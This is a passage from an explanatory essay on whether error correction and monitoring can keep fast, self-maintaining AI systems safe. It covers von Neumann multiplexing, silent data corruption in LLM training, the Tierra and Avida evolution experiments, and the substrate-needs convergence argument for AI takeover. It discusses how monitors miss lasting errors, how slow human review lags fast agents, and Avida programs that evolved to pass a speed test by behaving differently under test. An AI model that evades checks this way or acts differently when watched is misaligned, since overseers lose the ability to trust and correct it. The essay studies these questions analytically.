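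Several critics on the forum LessWrong thought that this went too far. RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency and doesn't measure how large the error is. A very capable model could make few errors, nearly all of them inconsistent, and still be dangerous. RobertM also argued that most of the experiments showed consistency staying the same or rising with model size, contrary to the impression the abstract gave. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the result on longer reasoning might come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the answers to a question look defensible than a short one can.

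In reply, the researchers admitted that some of their writing had overstated the implications and revised it. They defended the main finding and argued that inconsistent errors are still preferable because a model that goes wrong will not keep pursuing the same wrong goal. The objection about size seems valid against their broader conclusion, but it does not undermine the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors.

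The researchers also acknowledged that they had compared separate attempts and had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt tend to go in the same direction. This matters because if an agent's small errors all go one way during a long task, they add up as the errors in the Patriot's clock did, even if they go the other way on the next attempt. Such errors would look random across many attempts.

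## Can error correction keep pace with fast components?

Errors that don't cancel do little harm if something finds and repairs them soon enough. Mathematicians have proved that this can work even when the parts that make the repairs are as unreliable as everything else. But the proofs hold only if errors don't coincide too often, and in real hardware they sometimes do. Repairing a damaged message is also much easier than recognising a bad decision.

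### Majority voting

Suppose three components answer the same yes-or-no question, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Each component is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be wrong, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. So the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

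If p is 1%, this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about one in 3,400. The majority is therefore wrong about 34 times less often than a single component. With five components, it is wrong about once in 100,000 times. (If components are wrong more than half the time, voting makes things worse.)

The improvement is much smaller if the components share a weakness. Suppose each is still wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a shared power supply that makes all three fail together. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, which is only eight times better than one component. Adding more components cannot reduce this below 0.1%, because the power supply alone causes that many failures.

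### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The voter can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, calculated what happens if it gives the wrong output with probability ε and each of its inputs is wrong with probability η:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If both probabilities are 1%, the output is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single component. Voting is still worthwhile because it stops errors from building up. A memory cell with a 1% chance of flipping in each cycle is right only 57% of the time after 100 cycles, little better than chance. With a vote at every stage, the error rate stays near 1.03% however long the chain is. This works only if ε is below one in six. Above that, the voters add errors faster than voting removes them, and the output gets closer to random with each stage.

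But every vote needs three inputs with independent errors. If designers get them by building three copies of everything before the vote, and repeat this at each stage, a calculation with 160 successive steps needs about 3^160, or 2 × 10^76, components.

Von Neumann's solution was multiplexing. Designers replace each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same message. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are on, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each operation happens N times in parallel, and a restoring stage then brings the stray wires back into line. In the simplest restoring stage, voters take the wires in threes, so if 7% of the wires are wrong, the share falls to

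3(0.07)² − 2(0.07)³ ≈ 1.4%

plus whatever errors the voters add.

Von Neumann found that designers can make a network built from one standard type of logic component as reliable as they like by using larger bundles, but only if the components fail less than 1.07% of the time. The table assumes they fail 0.5% of the time and uses a later editor's correction of the arithmetic.

| Wires per bundle | Chance that an operation fails |
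|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in a billion billion |

A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time.

The machine also has to shuffle the wires between stages. If a voter makes an error, all the wires from it are wrong, so a later vote among them would correct nothing. In networks with feedback, an error can also return to the component that made it and stay there. Von Neumann warned that without enough randomness, errors may "be amplified instead of canceled out".

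### Grids that repair themselves

Multiplexing needs complicated wiring. The mathematician Andrei Toom found a much simpler arrangement, a flat grid of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. In every cycle, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours.

This lopsided rule removes patches of errors starting from one corner. Suppose a square of ten cells by ten is wrong and everything around it is right. The cell in the north-east corner has correct neighbours to its north and east, so the majority vote corrects it. The next diagonal row of cells then has correct neighbours on those sides and flips back in the following cycle. The square is gone after 19 cycles. A larger patch takes longer but shrinks in the same way.

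A more natural-looking vote among a cell and its four nearest neighbours lacks this property, because the straight edge of a large patch does not move. Gács writes in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that this vote seems to lose its information if errors turn 0s into 1s more often than 1s into 0s. Toom's rule tolerates such systematic errors.

Designers can stack the grids to compute with this method as well as store information. Each layer holds many copies of one cell of a simple computer, and every copy votes within its layer before taking the next step of the calculation. *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) gives a simplified proof that this works.

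A single line of cells is harder to protect. A cell at the edge of a long run of errors has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, with nothing nearby to indicate which are wrong. Gács solved this by grouping the cells into colonies. Each colony acts as one cell of a second, more reliable line, whose cells form colonies of their own, and so on. The error rate at each level is roughly the square of the rate at the level below. If the first level's rate is one in a thousand, three more levels would bring it to about one in 10^24.

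The results differ in what they assume about errors:

| Result | Assumption about errors | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | The components fail independently, and the voter never fails. | The majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. |
| Von Neumann's multiplexing | Every component fails with the same probability, below 1.07%, whatever the network is doing and whatever else has failed. | Large enough bundles make failure as unlikely as the designer wants. |
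| Gács's version of Toom's rule | A cell breaks the rule with probability at most ε, whatever happened earlier and whatever other cells do in the same cycle. ε is below about 3 in 10 trillion. | In an infinite grid, any given cell is wrong with probability at most 96ε, at any time. |
| Gács's line of cells | Any k cells all break the rule in the same cycle with probability at most ε^k, whatever happened earlier. | An infinite line can keep a stored value forever, with each cell right more than two-thirds of the time. |

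*Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) notes that Toom originally devised his argument for independent errors with the same probability everywhere. Gács's weaker assumptions let error rates vary from cell to cell and depend on the past. In effect, an enemy could choose the errors, as long as they did not coincide too often.

That condition is still strict. If ε is one in 10,000, the probability that ten particular cells all fail in the same cycle must be at most 10^-40. At a billion cycles a second, that allows about one such failure every 3 × 10^23 years. A power dip that disrupts all ten cells at once, even once a year, far exceeds that limit.

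Gács also assumes that faults are transient and change a cell's value but never the rule it follows. And "forever" applies only to infinite grids. Every finite noisy grid eventually loses its information, although for the rules known to work, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Correcting errors also releases heat, so the stacked version could not be built to an arbitrary size because heat from the cells in the middle could not escape.

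### Silent errors in computer chips

Memory chips and networks use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to the data so that a computer can locate a flipped bit and restore it. These codes need far less redundancy than von Neumann's bundles, but they protect only data in storage and in transit, not arithmetic. If a processor adds two numbers wrongly, it stores the wrong sum with a valid code, an error engineers call silent data corruption.

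Two papers from 2021 showed that processors in large fleets of computers regularly made errors without any warning. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit and colleagues at Meta traced missing files to a processor core that calculated 1.1^53 as 0 instead of about 156. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated files that contained data as empty and left them out. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. One core made matching mistakes when it encrypted and decrypted data, so a test on that core alone would have found nothing wrong, even though the data came out as gibberish when any other machine decrypted it.

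Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips and several weeks, so some silent errors are likely. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent errors during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied the effects of these errors using 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a sound one, step by step, with software that made any two sound machines give identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

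The errors came in bursts, and some machines made far more than others. The effect on each training step was usually small. Even on the worst machine, the errors changed the gradients (the numbers that determine how training adjusts a model) by at most 5.1%. But the models' weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones, while the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked the same as on the healthy machine.

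The drift usually did no harm. When Ma and colleagues gave an existing model extra training on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as those from the sound one. Shuffling the training data changed the answers at least as much. But on one task, the sound machine's model got 91% of questions right, while one faulty machine's model got none right because its training became unstable shortly before the end. Two other machines had similar problems earlier in training and recovered.

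Ma and colleagues also tried checksums, which compare a calculation's result with a short summary computed separately. These did not detect the errors reliably, and the team concluded that repeating calculations might be the best method. Their own monitoring, which compared results after every part of a calculation, slowed the chips down and seemed to make errors rarer. One machine rarely made errors under this close monitoring, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the team checked it less often. Tests that slow chips down may therefore make them look more reliable than they are in normal use.

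Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computing. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs less computing by deliberately corrupting calculations in small language models. Some of the errors that caused the largest immediate jumps in loss soon faded. The most lasting damage came from errors in the calculations that determine which words a model attends to, and these errors barely affected the loss at first. A monitor that detects only sudden jumps in loss can therefore miss the errors that do the most lasting damage.

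Xia and colleagues therefore repeat only those calculations. They monitor some of the others for unusual values, and rescale the gradients so that a flipped bit usually makes a number smaller instead of larger. On two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, this added 1.65% and 6.76% to training time. Under heavy corruption, unprotected training broke down completely, but protected training ended close to where it would have without errors. The monitor caught only 35% of small test errors in one model and 15% in the other. Correction can evidently work without catching every error, as long as the ones it misses stay small.

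This method assumes that faults are transient. A chip with a permanent defect might make the same error twice and appear to confirm the wrong result. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues study permanent defects for this reason in *LLM-PRISM* (2026), and warn that even minor deviations can compound over billions of updates. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) that a single error can occasionally disrupt training. Repeating the calculation on another chip would help catch permanent defects, but not a flaw that both chips share.

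### The error floor in quantum memory

Google's experiments with quantum computers show both how well error correction can work and what limits it. A qubit (quantum bit) is far less reliable than an ordinary memory cell. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes a memory that spreads one qubit's information over a grid of physical qubits and checks the grid for errors in every cycle. The memory's error rate roughly halved each time the grid was enlarged, from three qubits across to five and then to seven, as threshold theorems predict for components that are good enough. The largest version used 101 qubits and lost its information about once in 700 cycles.

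To study much rarer errors, the researchers used a simpler code that protects against only one of the two basic kinds of qubit error. The error rate fell very quickly as the code got larger, but then it stopped improving. About once an hour, or once in three billion cycles, a burst of errors hit many qubits together and overwhelmed the code.

The bursts pose the same problem as the shared power supply. As redundancy increases, independent errors become negligible, and the remaining failures come from events that make all the copies fail at once. A larger code of the same kind does little to prevent these, so reducing the failure rate further means finding and removing the cause of the bursts. An hour between failures would be excellent for a laboratory demonstration but inadequate for a calculation that takes days.

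### The case against correction in advanced AI

Ellen gives four main reasons why error correction could not keep a self-maintaining AI safe:

- It takes many pieces of code to work out what one piece of code does to its surroundings. Those pieces have side effects of their own, which would need still more monitoring.
- Errors become harder to define at higher levels. A flipped bit is clearly wrong, but it is much less clear what counts as an error in a neural network or in a decision.
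- Detection takes time. By the time a system has inspected a faulty component, the effects may already have spread beyond its control.
- The outside world can amplify tiny effects into large ones.

Critics reply that an AI could protect itself with error-correcting codes and checksums. A large population of copies could keep comparing their software and shut down any copy that had changed. If the AI was good enough at this, corruption would be negligible for as long as the universe lasted.

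The critics are right about copying. A good 256-bit checksum has about 10^77 possible values, so a random change to a program has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of leaving the checksum unchanged. If an AI suffered 10^30 such changes every second for a trillion years, the chance that any would go undetected is about 3 in 10^28. The checksum comparison also has to work, and enough intact copies have to survive, but redundancy can meet both requirements.

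The claim about monitoring is too strong. Checking a result often takes much less work than producing it, as Xia and colleagues' figures of 2% to 7% illustrate. Checking the checkers does not require an endless series of monitors either, because von Neumann's voters and Toom's cells correct one another with the same unreliable parts. However, these examples all concern departures from a known rule, while Ellen is talking about every physical side effect. No system could track all of those, but it may not need to, since one thermometer can monitor the combined heat of a billion transistors without following any of them. Monitoring depends on whether the harmful effects show up in something that somebody measures, and Ellen's argument does not prove that they won't.

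Small errors can grow into large differences without causing harm. Tiny errors gave Ma and colleagues' models quite different weights, but most of the models were just as good. A small disturbance in a sensitive system usually changes which outcome occurs without making outcomes worse on average. There are exceptions, such as the model that got every question wrong. The conclusion could also change if some errors helped components copy themselves, because selection would then favour those errors.

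### Preserving a message and judging an action

Ellen's point about defining errors is the strongest of the four. Suppose a doctor means to order 5 milligrams of a drug but types 50. An error-correcting code can make sure that the infusion pump receives exactly what the doctor typed, but it can't catch the doctor's mistake, because nothing in the message shows the intended dose. Comparing a thousand copies of the order wouldn't help, since they would all contain the same mistake.

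To catch this mistake, the pump needs some other standard, such as a maximum safe dose. Such limits are useful, and engineers can often add them. But a limit of 60 milligrams would let this order through, and a limit of 40 would block the dose for a rare patient who needed 50. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are bad, and may get it wrong or fail to foresee a situation.

The same is true of software. If every Patriot battery in the Gulf had checked its program against a master copy, the programs would have matched, because the master copy had the same clock error. A perfectly preserved AI would likewise keep any bad judgement it started with. Letting several AI agents vote on an action helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

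Critics also say that an AI with good enough values would foresee these problems and plan around them, or shut itself down if it could not. Ellen objects that this assumes the AI's values are already right and will stay right. The objection seems fair, since error-correcting codes can preserve good values but can't create them. But it doesn't establish Ellen's conclusion that safety is impossible. Some judgements are easy to check (a computer can verify a mathematical proof far more easily than find one), and others are easy to reverse. Ellen would need to show that the mistakes which escape every check add up to fatal harm, but has so far shown only that some mistakes will escape.

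### Detection delay

Fast components can check more often, but they also do more damage before a check. Let τ be the length of a component's cycle, and D the time between an error and its correction. The faulty component then completes

D/τ

cycles before anything stops it. If it does the same amount of harm in each cycle, the total harm is proportional to D/τ. If the error grows by a fraction g in each cycle, it is (1 + g)^(D/τ) times its original size when the correction arrives.

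If g is 1% and correction takes 100 cycles, the error grows to 2.7 times its original size. If engineers make both the components and the checker ten times faster, the error grows by the same factor but is corrected in a tenth of the time, so the extra speed helps. If they speed up only the components, the error has 1,000 cycles to grow and becomes about 21,000 times as large. Faster components are therefore dangerous when any part of the checking does not speed up with them.

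That slower part is often a person. In the table, the quantum memory's figures come from Google's 2024 paper and the rest are assumptions:

| System | Cycle | Time to correction | Cycles before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's quantum memory, with automatic error correction | 1.1 microseconds | 63 microseconds | 57 |
| AI agent that acts every 10 seconds, with hourly human review | 10 seconds | 1 hour | 360 |
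| The same agent, ten times faster | 1 second | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| Processor that a person can stop in 10 seconds | 1 nanosecond | 10 seconds | 10 billion |

A checker also has to handle errors as fast as they arrive. If a system makes 1,000 errors a second and its checkers can repair 900, the backlog grows by 100 a second, or 8.6 million a day, however quickly each repair is done. For similar reasons, Gács rejects running two large computers side by side and comparing their results from time to time. With enough components, both will probably contain errors by the first comparison, so neither can be reliably used to repair the other. Correction has to happen continuously, throughout the system, because stored information decays unless something actively maintains it, as Gács (1986) observed.

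A long delay is harmless if the error can't affect anything in the meantime. Google's quantum memory can tolerate a delay of 57 cycles because the computer records the errors and corrects for them when it reads out the result. A team that discovers a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until someone reviews it.

An AI could keep computing while it checks for errors, and delay only the actions that are hard to undo, such as giving a drug or opening a dam. This weakens Ellen's claim that detection always comes too late. Ellen argues that an AI could not pause all its code for inspection, because the inspecting code is part of the same system, but the AI would not have to pause everything.

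However, those actions can then happen no faster than the checks. A trading firm that holds each order for a minute while a person reviews it loses the advantage of trading in microseconds, so it has a strong incentive to skip the review.

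## Can faulty copies multiply and take over?

An error that gets past every check matters more if the faulty component can copy itself, because its copies may have the same fault. Most faulty copies work badly and soon die out, but a few copy themselves as well as the original or better. People disagree about whether real systems produce enough of these to matter.

### The error threshold

Too many copying errors will ruin a line of replicators, and in 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated the limit. He was thinking of the first self-copying molecules, but the calculation applies to any blueprint made of symbols.

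Suppose a blueprint has L symbols, and each symbol has a probability u of coming out wrong in a copy, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Suppose also that an original makes σ copies in the time a faulty version makes one. Only a fraction Q of those copies are perfect, so the originals hold their own against the faulty versions only if σQ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest blueprint that selection can maintain:

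L < (ln σ) / u

With a tenfold copying advantage (σ = 10) and one error per thousand symbols (u = 0.001), the limit is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 symbols.

The same model gives the long-run share of originals. If originals make up a fraction x of the population, the next generation has σQx originals out of a total of σx + (1 − x). The fraction stops changing when x = (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1).

| Symbols in the blueprint | Perfect copies | Originals in the long run |
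|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 3,000 | 5% | none |

Beyond the threshold, the replicators lose the original design but may go on copying. In this model, the faulty versions still multiply at a tenth of the original's speed. If every error is fatal, the line dies out only when each machine makes fewer than one perfect copy on average.

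The threshold depends much more on the error rate than on the copying advantage. Raising σ from 10 to 1,000 only triples the threshold, whereas making errors a hundred times rarer raises it a hundredfold. Computers copy so accurately that the threshold offers little protection against digital replicators. With a tenfold advantage, a program of a billion bytes could survive about one error per 3.5 billion bits, and ordinary error correction does far better. Such a program would keep its design intact while still mutating occasionally.

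Harmful mutations can also build up in a small population, where a faulty copy may replace a sound one by luck. Avida is software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) reports that 47 of 100 Avida populations with ten members died out, as did one of 100 with twenty members. Every population of thirty or more survived all 250,000 generations. So this kind of decay might wipe out a few escaped replicators, but probably not a large population.

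### Probes that wear out

Hardware can deteriorate from one copy to the next even if the blueprint stays perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, used this idea to explain why astronomers have found no alien machines in the solar system. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that flies to another star, builds copies of itself and sends them to more stars. Every machine tool is slightly inaccurate, so if a probe uses its own tools to build the next probe's tools, the inaccuracies can accumulate.

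Kowald's model assumes that each generation of probes works 5% less well than the last, so after n generations a probe works at 0.95^n of the original level. Copying takes longer as the level falls and becomes impossible below 10%, a level reached after 45 generations. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but need another 114,000 years for the next 100.

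Kowald acknowledges that decline is not inevitable. Cells face the same problem because ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, are partly made of protein. In mathematical models of ribosomes, if accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Living cells normally operate above that level, where the error rate stabilizes. Kowald argues that designers would build probes below the critical accuracy because such probes would be cheaper and copy themselves faster, and because nobody with a limited lifespan and budget would pay for exploration many thousands of years ahead.

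That may explain the absence of alien probes, but it doesn't offer much reassurance about replicators on Earth. If a single machine copies itself and the population doubles in each generation, there will be a trillion machines after 40 generations. If the first copy takes a thousand seconds and copying then slows down as it does for Kowald's probes, this takes only about three days.

The model also assumes that all copies decline equally. In reality, some would be slightly more accurate than others and would build more accurate copies. If that difference persisted, the more accurate probes would leave more descendants, and the decline might slow or stop. Kowald's model leaves out selection, so it cannot rule out that selection would save the probes.

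### Blueprints that cannot change gradually

The encryption rule in the Foresight Guidelines is meant to stop a replicator's design from changing gradually. In an ordinary blueprint, one wrong symbol might make a rod slightly longer, and the machine might still work, or even work better. In an encrypted blueprint, the same error scrambles the whole design into an effectively random one, and hardly any random blueprint describes a working machine.

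The designers would have to choose the encryption method carefully. With some common methods, one flipped bit in the encrypted data flips only one bit in the decoded data, which would defeat the purpose. Encryption also doesn't protect against worn tools or stop perfect copies from multiplying without limit.

Other safeguards are meant to stop machines from multiplying. Freitas and Merkle favour a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine depends on instructions transmitted from outside, and a "vitamin architecture", in which it needs an ingredient that does not exist in nature. An escaped machine would lack the instructions or the ingredient it needs. The guidelines also suggest designing machines to stop working on a set date. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator inherently safe if it cannot survive mutation, cannot evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. They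 want the law to ban all others.

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that building a runaway replicator would take deliberate and difficult engineering. The factories they described do not need machines that can move about, live off natural materials or mutate gradually, so a machine would have to gain several of these abilities at once by accident to become a runaway replicator.

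Suppose a fabricator lacks four abilities that it would need in the wild, and that copying errors supply each one once in a billion copies. All four then appear together once in 10^36 copies. Even if a trillion fabricators each made a copy every thousand seconds, producing one such copy would take about 3 × 10^19 years, roughly two billion times the age of the universe.

The odds are much higher if each ability is useful by itself. Among a trillion copies, about a thousand would have the first ability. If these multiplied, some of their descendants could acquire the second, and so on. Phoenix and Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on the halfway stages not being useful. That assumption seems right for a fabricator that runs on purified chemicals in a factory, where being able to digest leaves would not help it. The assumption would be much riskier for a machine already designed to operate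 outdoors.

### Counting the exceptions

The case that faulty copies can take over is largely a matter of numbers. Even if nearly all mutations are harmful or useless, a large, fast-breeding population may produce some that help with copying. The expected number of these is

N × G × U × f

where N is the population, G is the number of generations, U is the number of mutations per copy, and f is the fraction of mutations that leave the replicator both viable and fitter. (Fitter here means only that it leaves more copies.) Take a trillion machines and a thousand generations, with one mutation per million copies, and suppose that one mutation in a billion helps:

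10^12 × 10^3 × 10^-6 × 10^-9 = 1

So the population should produce one successful variant, though it could still die out by chance while it is rare. In a standard model from genetics, a variant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming established. If it does become established, it takes about 2,800 generations to make up half of a population of a trillion, which is about a month at a thousand seconds per generation.

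Short generations are the main reason to expect machines to evolve faster than living things. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) mentions a laboratory strain of *E. coli* bacteria that evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, a change that required many mutations. A machine that copied itself every thousand seconds would go through that many generations in a year.

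Each safeguard reduces one number in the formula. Vitamins limit N, error correction reduces U, and encryption reduces f. Because the formula multiplies these numbers, one very good safeguard can be enough. If a checksum misses only one change in 10^77, no population that could exist on Earth would be large enough to offset that.

The hardest number to estimate is f. It depends on both the design and the surroundings, since a change that is useless in one place may be an advantage in another. The best evidence about f comes from experiments in which researchers let computer programs evolve.

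### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer built by the ecologist Thomas Ray. Ray put a single program in its memory, with 80 instructions that did nothing except copy the program. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and when it was 80% full the system began deleting programs, usually starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Ray also made the copying unreliable, with about one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the first program's copies contained an error.

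Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour. One arose from a single flipped bit. The original program searched for markers to find its beginning, its end, and the part that did the copying. The flipped bit made the marker for the copying part match the end marker, so the program measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45.

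The short program had no copying instructions, so it could not reproduce by itself. But Tierra let programs run one another's code without overwriting it. When the short program searched for the missing instructions, it found a neighbour's and ran those. This did not damage the neighbour, but the two competed for space, and the short program was quicker to copy because of its length.

Later programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, and then a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control of the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the shortest program that evolved had only 22 instructions and copied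 itself almost six times as fast as the original.

Tierra shows that a faulty copy can succeed because it is faulty. The 45-instruction program had lost the most important part of the original, so it should have failed if broken copies die out. It survived because working copies were nearby.

However, Ray designed Tierra so that programs could evolve. Its language had only 32 instructions, and programs located code by matching patterns, so a program often still ran after a small change. Ray considered the machine code of real computers too brittle for evolution, because almost any change breaks the program, and he doubted that computer viruses would ever evolve. He notes that evolution in Tierra would not have started without mutations. Once the population was diverse, though, it could keep evolving without random errors, because sloppy parasites were moving pieces of code from one program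 to another. Eliminating copying errors might therefore not eliminate all variation.

### Programs that played dead

Avida works similarly, but its programs can get extra processor time by solving small problems such as adding two numbers, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains. The extra time lets them copy themselves faster.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, once tried to stop the programs from getting any faster at copying themselves. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

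The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but some programs now solved the speed-boosting problems only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still gain speed afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of programs copied in the main population and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors.

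Ofria's first two tests selected for programs that passed the test, whether or not they copied slowly. The same could happen with any check on mutating replicators that measures a substitute for the behaviour that matters. Ofria's last method worked because it measured the programs' copying speed directly and continuously.

When mutations are very common in Avida, slow programs that tolerate errors tend to beat fast ones that don't, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. This effect is called "survival of the flattest". Unreliable copying may therefore favour replicators that are harder to break.

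### Have computer viruses mutated in the wild?

Computer viruses are the best real-world test, because they have copied themselves on millions of machines that nobody designed for evolution. Most of the evidence suggests that faulty copies fail. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone and that, as far as anyone knew, people had designed all the new viruses. Ordinary PC machine code tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of the code. In software built for evolution experiments, a mutated program still works between several percent and several tens of percent of the time.

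Macro viruses, which spread through documents in the 1990s, were an exception. They were written in the simple programming languages that came with software such as Microsoft Word. Chess points out in *Mushy Mutating Macros* that programs in these languages contain a lot of text that a virus can do without, such as comments. Many macro viruses also carried several copies of the code that spread them, and Word could often skip a damaged line and carry on. Random corruption produced nearly all of the more than 70 known variants of one virus, NPAD. About half of NPAD's 100 lines rarely ran, so damage there usually did not stop it from spreading.

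Some viruses kept working after losing whole parts. Because of a bug, a virus called Rapi sometimes failed to copy all of its macros (small programs), and Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* describes two smaller versions that could still spread. Viruses also picked up parts from one another when they infected the same computer. Some of the mixtures stopped working, but Muttik's *Macro Viruses* (1999) reports that others spread perfectly well.

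Antivirus software created at least one variant. A virus called Dzt had two macros, and one of them could spread alone. If Dzt infected a computer that already had an older virus, some antivirus programs misidentified the mixture as the older virus. They deleted the macros whose names they recognised, including one of Dzt's, and left the other to spread. Bontchev points out that the software could avoid this by checking exactly what each macro contained before removing anything.

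The security company Bitdefender later found larger combinations. In a sample of 10 million files, it found 40,000 cases where one malicious program had infected another, probably by mistake. A virus that could not spread between computers on its own could then spread with the worm it had infected. The company had no evidence that the combinations did more damage than the two programs would separately, according to the *Phys.org* article *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012).

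Accidental variants do occur, and a few escaped detection, including a corrupted version of the CIH virus that Iliopoulos and colleagues say most scanners missed. But these variants mostly lost, damaged or borrowed existing code. None is known to have built up a complicated new ability through a series of mutations, and Chess expected people to keep writing the most important new viruses. This suggests that f is close to zero for ordinary machine code and higher for code with a lot of redundancy. Redundancy makes a program more reliable, but it also lets some mutations occur without breaking the program.

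### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry and Ellen apply the idea of selection to a future AI that maintains all its own hardware. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material that the AI's components are made of. It has five steps:

1. Parts wear out, so the AI has to keep making replacements. It also keeps learning and changing its code, so the population of components changes over time.
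2. Components affect their surroundings in ways that nobody planned. Some of these effects make it more likely that the same kind of component will be maintained, replaced or copied.
3. Components with such effects become more common.
4. Machines and people need different conditions. People need breathable air, food and temperatures within a narrow range, while electronics can operate in conditions that would kill people and need extreme heat and toxic chemicals to manufacture.
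5. The AI cannot detect and correct every effect, so the environment gradually shifts towards what the machines need, until people cannot live in it. Landry expects this to take less than 500 years.

This can happen even if the AI doesn't want more hardware. Suppose an AI's data centres run two versions of a maintenance program, and one happens to order spare parts for its own servers slightly earlier. Those servers break down less often, so over the years more of the data centres run that version. If the factories that make the parts pollute a river, the pollution increases, although no component aims to pollute.

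Critics reply that selection needs variation, and an AI could prevent variation by keeping exact copies of its software. This would work for code that is meant to stay fixed, but not for code that the AI changes on purpose as it learns, or for differences between pieces of hardware.

Another reply is that engineered designs are brittle, so random changes break them instead of improving them. The history of computer viruses supports this for machine code, but neural networks are much less brittle. Most of the models that Ma and colleagues trained on faulty chips worked just as well, even though they ended up with different weights.

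How components are copied matters more than how brittle they are. Living things inherit their parents' mutations, so changes accumulate over generations. A factory makes every chip from a master design, so a defect in one chip isn't copied into others. If the AI makes each copy from the previous one, the thousandth may contain errors from all thousand steps, whereas a thousand copies made directly from one master are each only one step away from it. Always copying from protected masters would remove most of the inheritance that evolution by mutation needs. Ellen could answer that the masters change as the AI redesigns its parts, and that components can influence those redesigns through their effects on the world, as the maintenance program does.

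Critics also argue that a unified AI could plan ahead and suppress selection among its parts. Engineers already improve machines far faster than selection does, and an AI that noticed a harmful trend could reverse it. Ellen replies that checks remove only the harmful variants they can detect, leaving the others free to spread.

The history of Avida gives some support to both sides. Ofria's first test had the problem Ellen describes, but the problem went away once Ofria measured the right thing. Cancer is a similar case. It begins when a cell acquires mutations that make it multiply at the body's expense, and it causes about one death in six worldwide. Yet the human body has tens of trillions of cells and usually suppresses such cells for decades. Elephants have far more cells than people but seem to die of cancer less often, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that makes damaged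 cells destroy themselves. So having more components does not necessarily mean having less control over them.

Landry and Ellen identify a real pressure, but they do not show that it must be stronger than the AI's efforts to resist it. To show that, they would need to estimate how quickly harmful variants spread and how quickly an AI could find and remove them. Their argument is more worrying if many separate AIs compete for hardware and energy, because then no single system can suppress selection among all of them.

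### Can AI agents evolve?

Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. The variation also has to be heritable. Whether AI agents meet these conditions depends on how people set them up.

| System | Do copies appear? | Do they inherit changes? | Do some versions spread more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one fixed model | Yes | No | No |
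| One agent that edits its own notes | No | No | No |
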